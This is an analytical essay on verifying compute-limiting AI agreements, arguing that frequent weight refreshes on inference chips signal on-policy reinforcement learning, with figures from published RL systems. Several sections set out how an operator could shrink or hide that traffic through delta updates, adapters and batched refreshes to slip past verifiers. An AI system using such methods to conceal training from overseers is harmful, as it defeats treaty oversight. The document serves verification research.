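# Frequent weight updates as a sign of on-policy reinforcement learning on inference clusters

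## Why reinforcement learning can run on hardware allotted for inference

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would restrict the training of new AI models but allow the use of existing ones. Training a model and running one (inference) use the same specialised chips, so such an agreement needs a way to tell the two apart. A state or company may hold an inference allocation, a set of chips that it is allowed to use for running models but not for training them. The operator runs these chips, and the verifier checks how the operator uses them, including whether they support a training run.

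Reinforcement learning makes that judgement difficult. In this training method, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks with many steps. Many of the machines in a large run may only generate the text of these attempts, and generating text is what an inference allocation is for. But these machines repeatedly need new versions of the model, whereas a service that answers users can run the same version for months.

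### What the chips compute

The argument rests on five terms:

- A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text: a short word, or a piece of a longer one.
- Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine which token the model is likely to produce next.
- A forward pass runs tokens through the weights and yields a prediction of the next token.
- A backward pass retraces that calculation from its result and works out how much each weight contributed.
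- The gradient is the outcome of the backward pass: for every weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would improve the result.

Inference consists of forward passes alone and leaves the weights as they are. Training adds the backward pass and then shifts each weight a little, as the gradient indicates. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict a vast body of existing text, and the chips run both passes throughout. Reinforcement learning normally comes later, as part of post-training, and it divides the work. Engineers call the model in training, in its current version, the policy. One turn of the loop goes like this:

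1. The system picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and sends it to a rollout worker. This is a machine, or a group of machines holding one copy of the model, that generates text and computes no gradients.
2. The rollout worker produces several rollouts, say eight. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It may run to thousands of tokens, and the model needs a forward pass for each new one.
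3. A scoring program marks every rollout. Suppose three reach the right answer and score 1, while five fail and score 0.
4. The trainer, the set of machines that computes gradients, compares each score with the group's average of 0.375. It makes the tokens of the three successful rollouts more likely (they lie 0.625 above the average) and those of the other five less likely (0.375 below). One such change of the weights is a trainer step, and in practice it draws on the rollouts for many prompts at once.
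5. The rollout worker loads the new weights in place of the old. This is a weight refresh, and the next prompt goes to a slightly different model.

GRPO, a common method, is based on comparing each rollout's reward with the group average. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every difference from the average is zero, so the prompt provides no training signal, even though the rollout worker used as much computation on it as on any other.

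Refreshing the weights keeps rollouts close to the current policy, which matters because a gradient computed from a rollout indicates how to improve the version of the model that generated it. If the policy has changed a good deal since then, the rollout shows mistakes that the policy no longer makes and omits the ones it has begun to make. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. Staleness is the number of trainer steps between the version that generated a rollout and the version being trained on it. Real systems tolerate some staleness, and the limit has to be calculated separately. However, a rollout worker that never received new weights would fall one step further behind with every trainer step.

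### Shared chips and separate chips

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of placing the trainer and the rollout workers. Under time-sharing, the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and computing gradients, and weight transfers stay within one process or one machine. Under space-sharing, the trainer and the rollout workers use separate chips, so generation and training can run at the same time, but new weights must cross a network.

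Operators have good reasons, unrelated to evading an agreement, to run training and generation on separate chips. Generation is often the slowest part of the loop, as Hu and colleagues note, and a few very long rollouts can hold up all the rest. Letting the trainer work while generation continues keeps expensive hardware busy. The rollout workers send rollouts and scores to the trainer, which sends back updated weights. The weights are usually much the larger load, because their size grows with the model. Hu and colleagues designed their system partly for cases in which the two sides sit in different clusters or data centres, so the trainer need not be in the same building as the rollout workers, or even under the same verifier.

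Time-sharing is easier for a verifier to detect because the chips under inspection periodically run backward passes, which a test for training can look for. With separate chips, an inference allocation can supply all of a run's rollouts using only forward passes, while the gradients are computed elsewhere, on the trainer.

Several of the checks that researchers have proposed look for gradients or the traffic they cause. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard limits on the connections between chips as especially promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, "enough for inference tokens but not training gradients". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips and marks five as relying on limits to bandwidth or latency. Such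 limits make sense against a large pre-training run, in which thousands of chips have to combine their gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training and say that agreements may later have to deal with inference or post-training. A rollout worker, though, sends no gradients. A group of 128 chips can hold a copy of a large model and generate with it at full speed behind the slow link, sending out only text. The slow link still delays incoming weights, and whether it delays them enough to hinder the run depends on how large the updates are and how often the run needs them.

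*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that a verifier check declared inference by repeating a random sample of it and comparing the outputs. Rollouts would pass this check if the operator declared the right weights, since the forward passes are genuine. The comparison shows what the chips computed, but not whether the operator wanted the text for reinforcement learning. However, if the check is fine enough to distinguish one version of the policy from the next, the operator has to declare each new version, and a long list of versions gives the verifier reason to ask why the weights change so often.

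### How one draft agreement treats rollouts

Whether any of this would break an agreement depends on the wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) brought the proposal out again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on AI safety. The text of November 2025 measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and sets these limits in Article IV:

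| Computation in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Article II counts reinforcement learning as a training run and any training run after pre-training as post-training, so reinforcement learning on an existing model falls under the lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues justify that ceiling by noting that, by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models are openly available, so nobody can stop people from using them, but an agreement can stop people from making large modifications to them.

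There is evidence that modest modifications matter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, an early model trained to reason at length. A small amount of reasoning training brought large gains on science and mathematics tests, and Epoch AI judges that spending the same computation on more pre-training would have brought almost none. The comparison is old for the field and covers only one pair of models, but it shows why a limit on post-training has to be well below the general limit.

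Article VII lets operators go on running existing AI services under continuous verification. It also allows the coalition's technical body to restrict bandwidth and latency between chips to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) draws the same line between inference on existing models and large-scale training.

Scher and colleagues do not specify in their draft whether the computation spent on generating rollouts counts towards the 10²³ FLOP. It arguably does, because the definition covers reinforcement learning as a whole and rollouts are an essential part of it. An operator could answer that only the trainer's work is training, because rollout workers do not change any weights. The reporting rule suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of pre-training. It requires a party to hand over all the training data before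 a run begins, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates most of that data during the run.

A rough calculation shows how much counting rollouts toward the 10²³ FLOP limit would reduce what the trainer may use. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and a backward pass about 4. A token that the run generates once and trains on once then takes 2 FLOP per weight on the rollout worker and 6 on the trainer, which has to run its own forward pass before the backward pass. Rollouts make up a quarter of the total, so counting them would cut the trainer's share from 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the trainer uses only one generated token in four, because many prompts yield no useful difference in scores, rollouts make up 57 per cent and the trainer's share falls to about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. Rollouts can occupy most of the hardware even when they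 account for a minority of the FLOP, because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

The choice of chips therefore matters more than the number. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under favourable assumptions, such a cluster needs 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP of training; 10²³ would take 73 days. So few chips don't have enough memory to train the very largest models, but they could secretly do the training for a smaller model if a monitored inference allocation elsewhere generated the rollouts.

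Scher and colleagues describe the first task of monitoring as distinguishing inference on existing AIs from the training of new ones. The word "existing" gives a firmer basis for that distinction than the FLOP count does. A policy in the middle of a training run is hard to describe as an existing AI, since its current version may be minutes old. On that reading, an operator who generates rollouts with it is outside the permitted category regardless of the total FLOP count, and a verifier can ask the factual question of whether the weights on the chips have changed.

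### The proposed sign

If an inference allocation generates the rollouts for an on-policy or nearly on-policy run, its chips must keep receiving new versions of the policy's weights for as long as the run lasts. Serving a fixed model doesn't require these updates, so frequent updates are a sign of such a run.

A verifier may count only new weights, so a machine that reloads the same version after a fault does not qualify. The new weights must also keep arriving, because a single change of model is ordinary. They need not arrive as a full copy, since an operator can send only the weights that changed (a delta update) or a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour (an adapter). A long period without new weights is good evidence against an on-policy run on those chips, provided that the verifier can see every route by which weights could enter. A steady stream of new weights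 is weaker evidence for such a run, because it may have other causes. Under the draft agreement, even a proven run could be lawful if it was small enough or had approval, unless the allocation was reserved strictly for inference.

The value of the sign depends on three questions:

- How often must new weights arrive, and how much data does each refresh involve? Frequent, large transfers are hard to hide in other traffic.
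- How long can an operator delay a refresh before training suffers? If a run can wait for days, its pattern of updates may come to resemble a normal schedule of model releases.
- What else looks the same? Operators replace models, correct faults, start additional copies when demand rises and serve customers who each have their own adapter, and all of this loads weights onto chips that train nothing.

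## Working out how often, and how much, a training run must send

The interval between weight refreshes depends on how long the trainer takes to produce new weights. In published training systems, it ranges from about nine seconds in a quick mathematics run to at most an hour and a half in a large production run. The size of each refresh depends on the model and on how the operator encodes the change. A full copy of a model with a trillion weights is one or two terabytes, and a steady stream of such copies would be hard to miss. However, an operator can usually send about a hundredth of that, because very few of the stored numbers change between versions.

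### One refresh, step by step

*ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to the case a verifier would worry about. Alibaba uses RollArt to train models on tasks with many turns, such as repairing software. In the tests, the trainer and many of the rollout workers ran in separate clusters connected by Ethernet. Those rollout workers ran on Nvidia H20s, which have fast memory but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of the H800s used for training.

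RollArt works in iterations. In each one the trainer processes a batch of rollouts, and at the end it has a new version of the weights to send. (An iteration may contain several trainer steps, which matters for the size of the update.) One iteration goes like this:

1. The coordinating software waits until enough scored rollouts have accumulated to fill a batch.
2. It stops the rollout workers from taking new requests. Unfinished rollouts stay where they are.
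3. Every rollout worker loads the latest weights, which the trainer produced in the previous iteration.
4. Generation resumes.
5. The rollout workers rebuild their caches for the unfinished rollouts and carry on with them.
6. Meanwhile the trainer works on the batch from the first step, which yields the next version.

The cache in the fifth step is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has already processed, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. The old weights produced those results, so RollArt recomputes them with the new weights. A rollout that has reached 40,000 tokens then needs a forward pass over all 40,000 before the model can generate the next one. Every refresh therefore requires some extra computation on the rollout workers, in addition to the transfer.

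Before the third step, the software has to divide the weights differently. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice, and the trainer's slices rarely match the rollout workers'. The trainer also has to store gradients and its optimiser's running averages. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these take four times as much memory as the weights alone, so the trainer usually spreads the model over more chips. In the paper's fastest run of a model with 405 billion weights, the trainer divided each copy among 16 chips and the rollout workers among 8. The two sides may also order, pack or round the numbers differently, and the software converts them during the transfer.

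RollArt splits the weights into pieces of about a gigabyte. The trainer writes them once, over the slower link between the clusters, to a store in ordinary computer memory, and the rollout workers fetch them from there over the faster links inside their own cluster. For a model with 32 billion weights (61 GB), writing to the store took 127 seconds and fetching took another 30. The rollout workers kept generating for most of this time and waited for only 9.6 seconds. A verifier would therefore have more to detect by measuring incoming data, which arrives at roughly half a gigabyte per second for two minutes, than by looking for a pause in generation of about ten seconds.

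### Faster and looser ways to deliver weights

LlamaRL, which Meta built for its Llama models, doesn't use the intermediate store. Each training chip writes its slice directly into the memory of the chips that need it, over the fast links within and between machines. Wu and colleagues report that this took 2.31 seconds for the model with 405 billion weights. For a model with 70 billion, LlamaRL took 1.15 seconds and OpenRLHF, an open-source system, took 111.65. Wu and colleagues attribute delays like OpenRLHF's to slow reloading of weights, not to the network between machines. Direct transfer at this speed requires the trainer and the rollout workers to share one very fast network. An inference allocation with restricted outside links wouldn't share such a network with the trainer. LlamaRL is therefore a poor guide to how weights would enter such an allocation, though it does indicate how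 often a run would ideally refresh them.

*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lets rollout workers update at different times instead of all at once. Every rollout machine runs a relay, a small program that holds the latest weights in the machine's ordinary memory. The trainer sends each new version to one relay and then resumes training, after 1.40 seconds for a model with 72 billion weights. That relay passes the weights down a chain to the others, and 127 of them had the new version in less than 1.6 seconds. Each rollout worker loads the weights from its own machine when it finishes its current batch of rollouts. In a run with a 32-billion-weight model, a rollout took 290 seconds on average and up to 828, so workers finish their batches at quite different times.

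In Laminar, different rollout workers may be running different versions of the weights at any moment, and no single spike marks the refresh. Every version reaches every machine, but a worker busy with a long rollout may skip loading one or more of them, so monitoring could count more network transfers than loads onto the chips. Laminar also has no caches to rebuild, since it normally changes the weights only between batches.

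Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, treat the choice between waiting and continuing as two switches. The trainer can copy its new weights into ordinary memory first and resume training while the transfer runs. Rollout workers can likewise receive the weights into ordinary memory and go on generating until everything has arrived. The switches give four modes, which Jiang and colleagues timed on a model with 30 billion weights:

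| Trainer copies to ordinary memory first | Rollout worker receives into ordinary memory first | Average idle time per chip |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.14 s |
| No | Yes | 0.40 s |
| Yes | No | 0.44 s |
| Yes | Yes | 0.61 s |

The simplest mode performed best because the test machines had 400 GB/s of network bandwidth each, so the extra copying in the other modes took longer than the transfer. Jiang and colleagues expect the other modes to work better when the trainer and the rollout workers are in separate clusters or lack a fast network. An inference allocation that served a trainer elsewhere would be in that position, and would probably show a long background transfer into ordinary memory followed by a short load onto the chips.

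WeightBridge also comes with a formula for the shortest possible transfer. All the trainer's machines together must send out at least one copy of the model, and each rollout machine must take in the part that it needs. The slower of these two sets the minimum:

minimum time = the larger of (model size ÷ trainer's total outgoing bandwidth) and (data needed by a rollout machine ÷ that machine's incoming bandwidth)

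The largest model in the tests, Kimi K2, has 1.03 trillion weights and takes up 2.05 TB. Each copy was spread over four rollout machines, so each machine needed about 0.51 TB, which takes at least 1.3 seconds to send at 400 GB/s. The measured time was 2.12 times the minimum, or about 2.7 seconds by this calculation. Sending the full 2.05 TB over a single 200-gigabit link, like the one between Alibaba's clusters, would take at least 82 seconds.

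Operators have good commercial reasons to speed up these transfers. Jiang and colleagues observed a production run in which chips sat idle for up to 27 per cent of the time, waiting for weights. The engineering is also becoming easy to obtain. An AI coding agent added WeightBridge to an open-source training system in about 25 minutes and cut the transfer time for the 30-billion-weight model from 3.57 seconds to 0.18 seconds.

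### What the published systems report

No paper gives every quantity that a verifier would want. The table collects what the four papers report in absolute figures.

| System | Weights in the model | Time per iteration | When rollout workers refresh | Size of a full copy | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RollArt | 8 billion | 366 s on average | Every iteration | 15.3 GB | 32 s into the store, 6 s out of it |
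| RollArt | 32 billion | Only as ratios | Every iteration | 61.0 GB | 127 s into the store, 30 s out of it |
| RollArt, production run | Hundreds of billions | Up to 1.5 hours | Every iteration | Not stated | Not stated |
| LlamaRL | 8 billion | 8.9 s | Every iteration | Not stated | 0.04 s (for 7 billion) |
| LlamaRL | 70 billion | 20.7 s | Every iteration | Not stated | 1.15 s |
| LlamaRL | 405 billion | 59.5 s | Every iteration | Not stated | 2.31 s |
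| Laminar | 72 billion | Not stated | When its own batch ends | Not stated | Under 1.6 s between relays |
| WeightBridge | 30 billion | Not stated | Every iteration | 61.1 GB | 0.18 s |
| WeightBridge | 1.03 trillion | Not stated | Every iteration | 2.05 TB | Only as a multiple of the minimum |

The 366 seconds for RollArt come from a separate profiling run on 32 chips, so the first row combines two set-ups.

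Hu and colleagues collected public figures for the time taken to transfer the weights of models of about a terabyte: 740 seconds for the open-source systems Slime and Miles, at most 20 seconds for Moonshot AI's checkpoint-engine and at most 10 seconds for AWex. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run with rollout workers spread across the world. Sending them 62 GB over ordinary internet connections took 14 minutes per round on average, so reinforcement learning can proceed over links far slower than those of a data centre, even when sending full copies of the weights.

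Transfer times depend on the network, but the interval between refreshes depends much more on the tasks. LlamaRL's iterations were short because it used mathematics problems with short answers, made four attempts at each, and ran on 256 to 1,024 chips. RollArt's profiling run used a model no bigger than LlamaRL's smallest, but its iterations took about forty times as long. The model was repairing software inside test environments, and only 54 per cent of the time went on generation, with 23 per cent on training and 15 per cent on starting the environments. When environments failed to start properly, the average iteration time rose to 513 seconds.

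Alibaba's production run used more than 3,000 chips, with five generating rollouts for every one training. Its longest iteration lasted an hour and a half because the trainer had to wait for enough finished rollouts. Developers are moving towards longer tasks, which make weight updates less frequent unless the operator adds rollout workers. A verifier who expects new weights every minute could therefore miss the kind of run that matters most.

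### The average traffic

The quantities in the table combine into a simple formula:

average traffic per replica = bytes per refresh ÷ refresh interval

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. Sending a full copy to each replica every five minutes requires an average of about 3.3 GB/s per replica, or about 6.7 GB/s at two bytes per weight.

The published runs fall on both sides of this figure. RollArt's run with an 8-billion-weight model averages 42 MB/s, or 15.3 GB every 366 seconds. LlamaRL's largest run would average about 6.8 GB/s per replica if the weights crossed the network at one byte each, the precision its rollout workers used. If a production run like Alibaba's had 400 billion weights at two bytes each, sending full copies would average about 150 MB/s even at the longest interval of an hour and a half.

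The amount of traffic the verifier measures depends heavily on where it measures. If eight replicas of the trillion-weight model each fetched their own copy from the trainer, 27 GB/s would cross the border of the allocation. With RollArt's store or Laminar's relays, only one copy crosses the slow link and the machines inside pass it on, so the traffic at the border stays at 3.3 GB/s however many replicas there are. This doesn't reduce the load on each machine's own network port, which is also a better measure of how many replicas are taking part.

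The peak data rate can be far above the average, because rollout workers that stop for a refresh need the data quickly. Miahi and Belilovsky give the example of a model with 7 billion weights (14 GB) that computes for 50 seconds between transfers. To keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, the transfer has to finish in about 5.6 seconds, which requires a link of 20 gigabits per second. The average over the whole cycle is only 2 gigabits per second. Rollout workers that keep generating while the weights arrive could use a link with a capacity close to that average, and their traffic would be nearly constant, with no regular spikes to detect.

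### Why an update can be a hundred times smaller

All these figures assume that the operator sends every weight every time, which is wasteful because of how computers round numbers.

A trainer keeps two copies of each weight. The main copy uses 32 bits and records very small changes. For the forward pass, the software rounds the main copy to a shorter format, usually the 16-bit format BF16. Rollout workers need only the rounded copy. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gap between adjacent values depends on the number's size. For weights near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012.

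Suppose a weight starts exactly on one of these values and every trainer step adds 0.000001 to the main copy. The rounded copy changes only when the main copy passes the midpoint between two values, which is 0.00006 away. That takes about 60 steps, and each further change takes about 120. In a large model, the main copies are scattered between the midpoints, so roughly one weight in 120 crosses a midpoint at any one step. The other 99 per cent or so of the rounded weights that a rollout worker uses stay the same, although nearly all the main copies have changed.

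Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many weights change at each training step in five open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They trained each model on mathematics problems for 400 steps, repeated the runs with four random seeds and compared the BF16 weights bit by bit after every step. On average about 99 per cent of the weights were unchanged, and even in the worst steps the share stayed above 98 per cent. About 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but most of the resulting changes were too small to survive rounding. As a rule of thumb, BF16 loses a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight.

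The size of the changes depends on the learning rate, the setting that scales each trainer step. Miahi and Belilovsky used 0.000003, and in their tests training became unstable above about 0.000005. An operator therefore can't easily use large steps, and small steps make the updates sparse. LlamaRL's experiments used a learning rate fifteen times lower, which should leave even fewer changed values. This sparsity also depends on rounding, and earlier work that Miahi and Belilovsky cite found that it disappears when the whole run uses 32 bits.

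Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained a model with 30 billion weights under five variants of reinforcement learning, including one with multi-turn tasks, and between 99.3 and 99.4 per cent of BF16 values stayed the same at each refresh. Across four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, the unchanged share was about 98 per cent or more from the first refresh, and the largest model soon exceeded 99.5 per cent. The changes were spread widely enough that only about one block of weights in twenty had none, so an operator can't save much by skipping unchanged blocks and has to pick out the individual values that changed.

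Both groups turned this into a working delta update. PULSESync, the method of Miahi and Belilovsky, has four stages:

1. The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous version and lists the positions that differ.
2. It records the new value at each of these positions.
3. It stores the positions as distances from one to the next, which are smaller numbers, and compresses the result.
4. The rollout worker unpacks the list and overwrites those values in its own copy.

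The list holds the new values, not differences to be added, so the rollout worker's weights match the trainer's bit for bit. For a model with 7 billion weights, each update shrinks from 14 GB to 140 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky also ran the method over the public internet and report a reduction of more than a hundredfold.

SparseRL-Sync, the system of Hu and colleagues, also sends positions and values. Its updates are 32 to 54 times smaller than a full copy before compression and about 60 to 101 times smaller after it. Because the positions take up space too, 99 per cent sparsity reduces the size by less than a factor of 100 before compression. If a position takes four bytes and a value two, each changed weight takes six bytes, compared with two in a full copy. With 0.6 per cent of weights changed, the update is 1.8 per cent of the size of a full copy, or about 55 times smaller. In a test over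 500 training steps, rewards with SparseRL-Sync were almost indistinguishable from those with full copies. Hu and colleagues give a transfer time of about one second for a model of around a terabyte, and they list Composer2 as a system already using delta updates at that scale.

Each refresh of the trillion-weight model moves 10 GB at a hundredth of its full size, which averages about 33 MB/s with a refresh every five minutes. The table shows other intervals for the same model at one byte per weight, assuming one trainer step per refresh.

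| Refresh interval | Full copy | Delta update, 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.7 GB/s | 167 MB/s |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 GB/s | 33 MB/s |
| 1 hour | 278 MB/s | 2.8 MB/s |

The factor of 100 is for 16-bit weights, and updates may be even smaller with one byte per weight. Hu and colleagues found that, with the 30-billion-weight model rounded to an 8-bit format, only 0.066 per cent of values changed. At four bytes for each position and one for the value, an update would be 300 times smaller than a full copy, and the five-minute case would need about 11 MB/s. This is a single measurement on one model. Many 8-bit formats also use a common scale for a group of weights, and if the software recalculates the scale, every value in the group can change at once.

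A delta update works only if the rollout worker already holds the exact version that the update modifies. A replica that starts late, or that loses its memory in a fault, needs a full copy or every update since the last version it had. A verifier would therefore see at least one full load per replica, followed by a long series of small ones. The full load looks like the start of any ordinary service, so only the small loads distinguish the run.

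### Sending several steps together

An operator can also let several trainer steps pass and send their combined effect. The combined update is larger than a single one but much smaller than the sum of the separate updates, partly because many of the same weights change repeatedly. In the tests of Hu and colleagues, by the tenth refresh, about three quarters of the changed positions had already changed at an earlier one. A weight near a midpoint may also cross it and return, in which case the combined update leaves it out.

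Miahi and Belilovsky compared versions up to eight steps apart and found that more than 98 per cent of the weights were still the same. One combined update would therefore carry less than 2 per cent of the weights, while eight separate updates of 1 per cent each would carry 8 per cent in total. In the trillion-weight example, suppose the trainer takes one step every five minutes and the operator sends an update every 40 minutes. Each update is then at most about 20 GB, which is only 50 times smaller than a full copy. But the average traffic is about 8 MB/s, compared with 33 MB/s if the operator sent an update after every step.

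Sending weights less often makes the inference cluster's copy more stale, though some delay of this kind is already normal. In the Laminar experiments, the trainer updated the weights 16 times in each iteration and sent only the final version.

The saving shrinks as the gap between updates grows. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5 to 30 per cent of the weights differed between widely spaced checkpoints (saved versions of the model). When that many weights change, using one bit per weight to mark whether it changed takes less space than listing the positions of the changed weights. On that basis, an update for a 16-bit model would be about nine times smaller than a full copy if 5 per cent of the weights changed, and about three times smaller if 30 per cent did. An operator who refreshes rarely therefore sends fewer but much larger updates. For the trillion-weight model at two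 bytes per weight, each would run to hundreds of gigabytes, about as much data as loading a smaller model.

### Adapters

An operator can leave the main weights unchanged and train an adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA, trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix and adds their product to it. If the large matrix has m rows and n columns, the two thin ones have r × (m + n) weights in total, where r, the rank, is a small number the operator chooses. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which has about 67 million weights, a rank-16 adapter has 262,144, or 256 times fewer.

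Whether an adapter is smaller than a delta update depends on the shapes of the model's matrices. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller matrices and use only a few of them for each token. For a matrix of 7,168 by 2,048, a rank-16 adapter is only about 100 times smaller than the matrix. If nearly all of the trillion weights were in matrices of that shape, an adapter covering all of them would have 10 billion weights. At two bytes each, that is 20 GB, twice the size of the delta update in the five-minute example. Rank 1 would cut it to about 1.3 GB, or an average of 4 MB/s. An operator could also leave the experts unchanged and adapt only the layers that every token passes through. If those layers had 20 billion weights in matrices of the larger size, a rank-16 adapter would be about 160 MB and average 0.5 MB/s.

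Delta updates probably add little to this. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, and BF16 values are very closely spaced near zero, so most of the small early changes to that matrix survive rounding.

We can't judge from these sizes how well an adapter learns. An adapter may be enough because scores carry little information. If the scoring program marks each of 2,048 rollouts in a batch right or wrong, the marks contain at most 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. Even a rank-1 adapter with hundreds of millions of weights has ample room for that over thousands of steps. However, ordinary reinforcement learning spreads its changes widely. In the model with 30 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the blocks belonging to experts changed at every one of ten successive refreshes. An adapter that leaves out the experts can't reproduce such changes directly, though they may still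 follow a simple pattern that a low-rank adapter can capture. Settling the question requires comparing finished models, and the answer may differ between a short run on mathematics and a long one on many kinds of task.

A cautious verifier would assume that adapters work well enough to be worth using. A limit based on full copies of the weights would miss a stream of 160 MB adapter files, and a check of only the main weights would show no change throughout the run.

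## Working out how long a training run can wait between updates

In most published systems, rollout workers load new weights after every iteration, but training doesn't require this. Some methods can train on rollouts hundreds of trainer steps old and still reach about the same accuracy as on-policy training, at least in models of up to 32 billion weights. How long a run can wait between updates depends on how many steps of staleness its method tolerates and how long each step takes.

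### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

Suppose an older version of the policy attacked a certain kind of equation by guessing in half of its rollouts and by algebra in the rest. The current version guesses in only one rollout in twenty. If the trainer uses the old rollouts as they are, half of its corrections concern guessing, which the policy has almost given up. The trainer can compensate by weighting each token by its importance ratio:

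importance ratio = probability of the token under the current policy ÷ probability of the token under the version that generated it

Both probabilities take the preceding text as given. In the example, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 for choosing to guess and 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 for choosing algebra. Weighted by these ratios, the old rollouts have the same mix of methods as new ones would.

The trainer therefore needs the probability each token had when the rollout worker generated it. The worker can record this probability and send it with the text. Alternatively, the trainer can keep a copy of the old weights and recalculate the probability, so the worker still has to send only text. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an Apple training system that recalculates the probabilities because generation and training software round numbers differently and can give slightly different probabilities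 even with identical weights.

Ratios far from 1 can make training unstable, since a few tokens may dominate the gradient. GRPO therefore clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Take one token from a successful rollout in the earlier group of eight, where success put a rollout 0.625 above the group's average. (GRPO also divides this figure by the spread of the scores, which makes no difference to the example.)

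1. The version that generated the rollout gave the token a probability of 0.20.
2. A few trainer steps later, the current policy gives it 0.23. The ratio is 1.15, which is within the limits, so the trainer goes on making the token more likely.
3. After more steps the probability is 0.26 and the ratio 1.3. Clipping replaces 1.3 with 1.2, and the token contributes 1.2 × 0.625 = 0.75 to the quantity that the trainer is maximising. A small change in the token's probability no longer alters this figure, so the token's gradient is zero and the trainer learns nothing more from it.

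If the rollout had failed, the trainer would use the full ratio of 1.3, because training should still make the token less likely. Clipping only stops changes once the ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, which means above 1.2 in successful rollouts and below 0.8 in failed ones.

More tokens fall outside the clipping limits as rollouts get older. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained a model with 32 billion weights and found that GRPO clipped 0.05 per cent of tokens when the rollouts were nearly fresh and 1.22 per cent when they were 256 steps old. That is still a small share, but clipping mostly affects tokens at points where the model was unsure how to continue, typically words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that begin or connect steps of reasoning. *BAPO* (2025) reports the same rise in clipping under GRPO, along with less stable training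 and a faster loss of variety in the policy's output.

Long rollouts make the correction harder. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01 give a ratio of about 21,000. Such numbers are useless as weights, so most methods correct each token separately and ignore how likely the current policy was to reach that point in the text. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting error, and this bound grows exponentially with the total deviation of the tokens' ratios from 1.

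### Lag, repeated use and elapsed time

Researchers use the word "staleness" for different quantities, and an estimate can be badly wrong if it confuses them.

Zheng and colleagues use it for lag in trainer steps, the sense defined earlier, and their trainer uses each rollout only once.

Other researchers measure staleness by how many steps the trainer takes with one batch of rollouts. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes 24 updates on the same batch as "24× stale data", and Li, Li and colleagues say staleness increases when they go from 4 updates per batch to 16. This number doesn't determine how often rollout workers need new weights, because a trainer could keep reusing an old batch while fresh rollouts from newer weights arrived every minute.

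Reusing the same rollouts can also do damage by itself, as Pan (2026) found through a bug described in *Probe the Harness*. Pan's software queued rollouts so that each batch would be 32 steps old when the trainer used it, but while the queue filled, the trainer used the first batch of 48 rollouts for 33 steps in a row. Runs with one common correction ended with an average reward of zero. When Pan filled the queue with different batches beforehand, the same method reached 0.70. The age of the rollouts followed the same schedule in both cases, so repetition caused the failure.

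A verifier usually measures elapsed time, such as the minutes between two refreshes. Converting lag into elapsed time requires knowing how long each trainer step takes. If each iteration is one trainer step, a lag of 16 steps lasts about 2.4 minutes in LlamaRL's fastest run. It lasts a day if every iteration takes an hour and a half, as Alibaba's longest production iteration did.

### How much lag training tolerates

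Zheng and colleagues trained six models on mathematics problems, with rollouts that were either nearly fresh or 256 steps old. Each iteration contained four trainer steps, so the nearly fresh rollouts were up to three steps old. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on eight mathematics tests. M2PO is Zheng and colleagues' proposed method.

| Model | GRPO, fresh rollouts | GRPO, lag of 256 | M2PO, lag of 256 |
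|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
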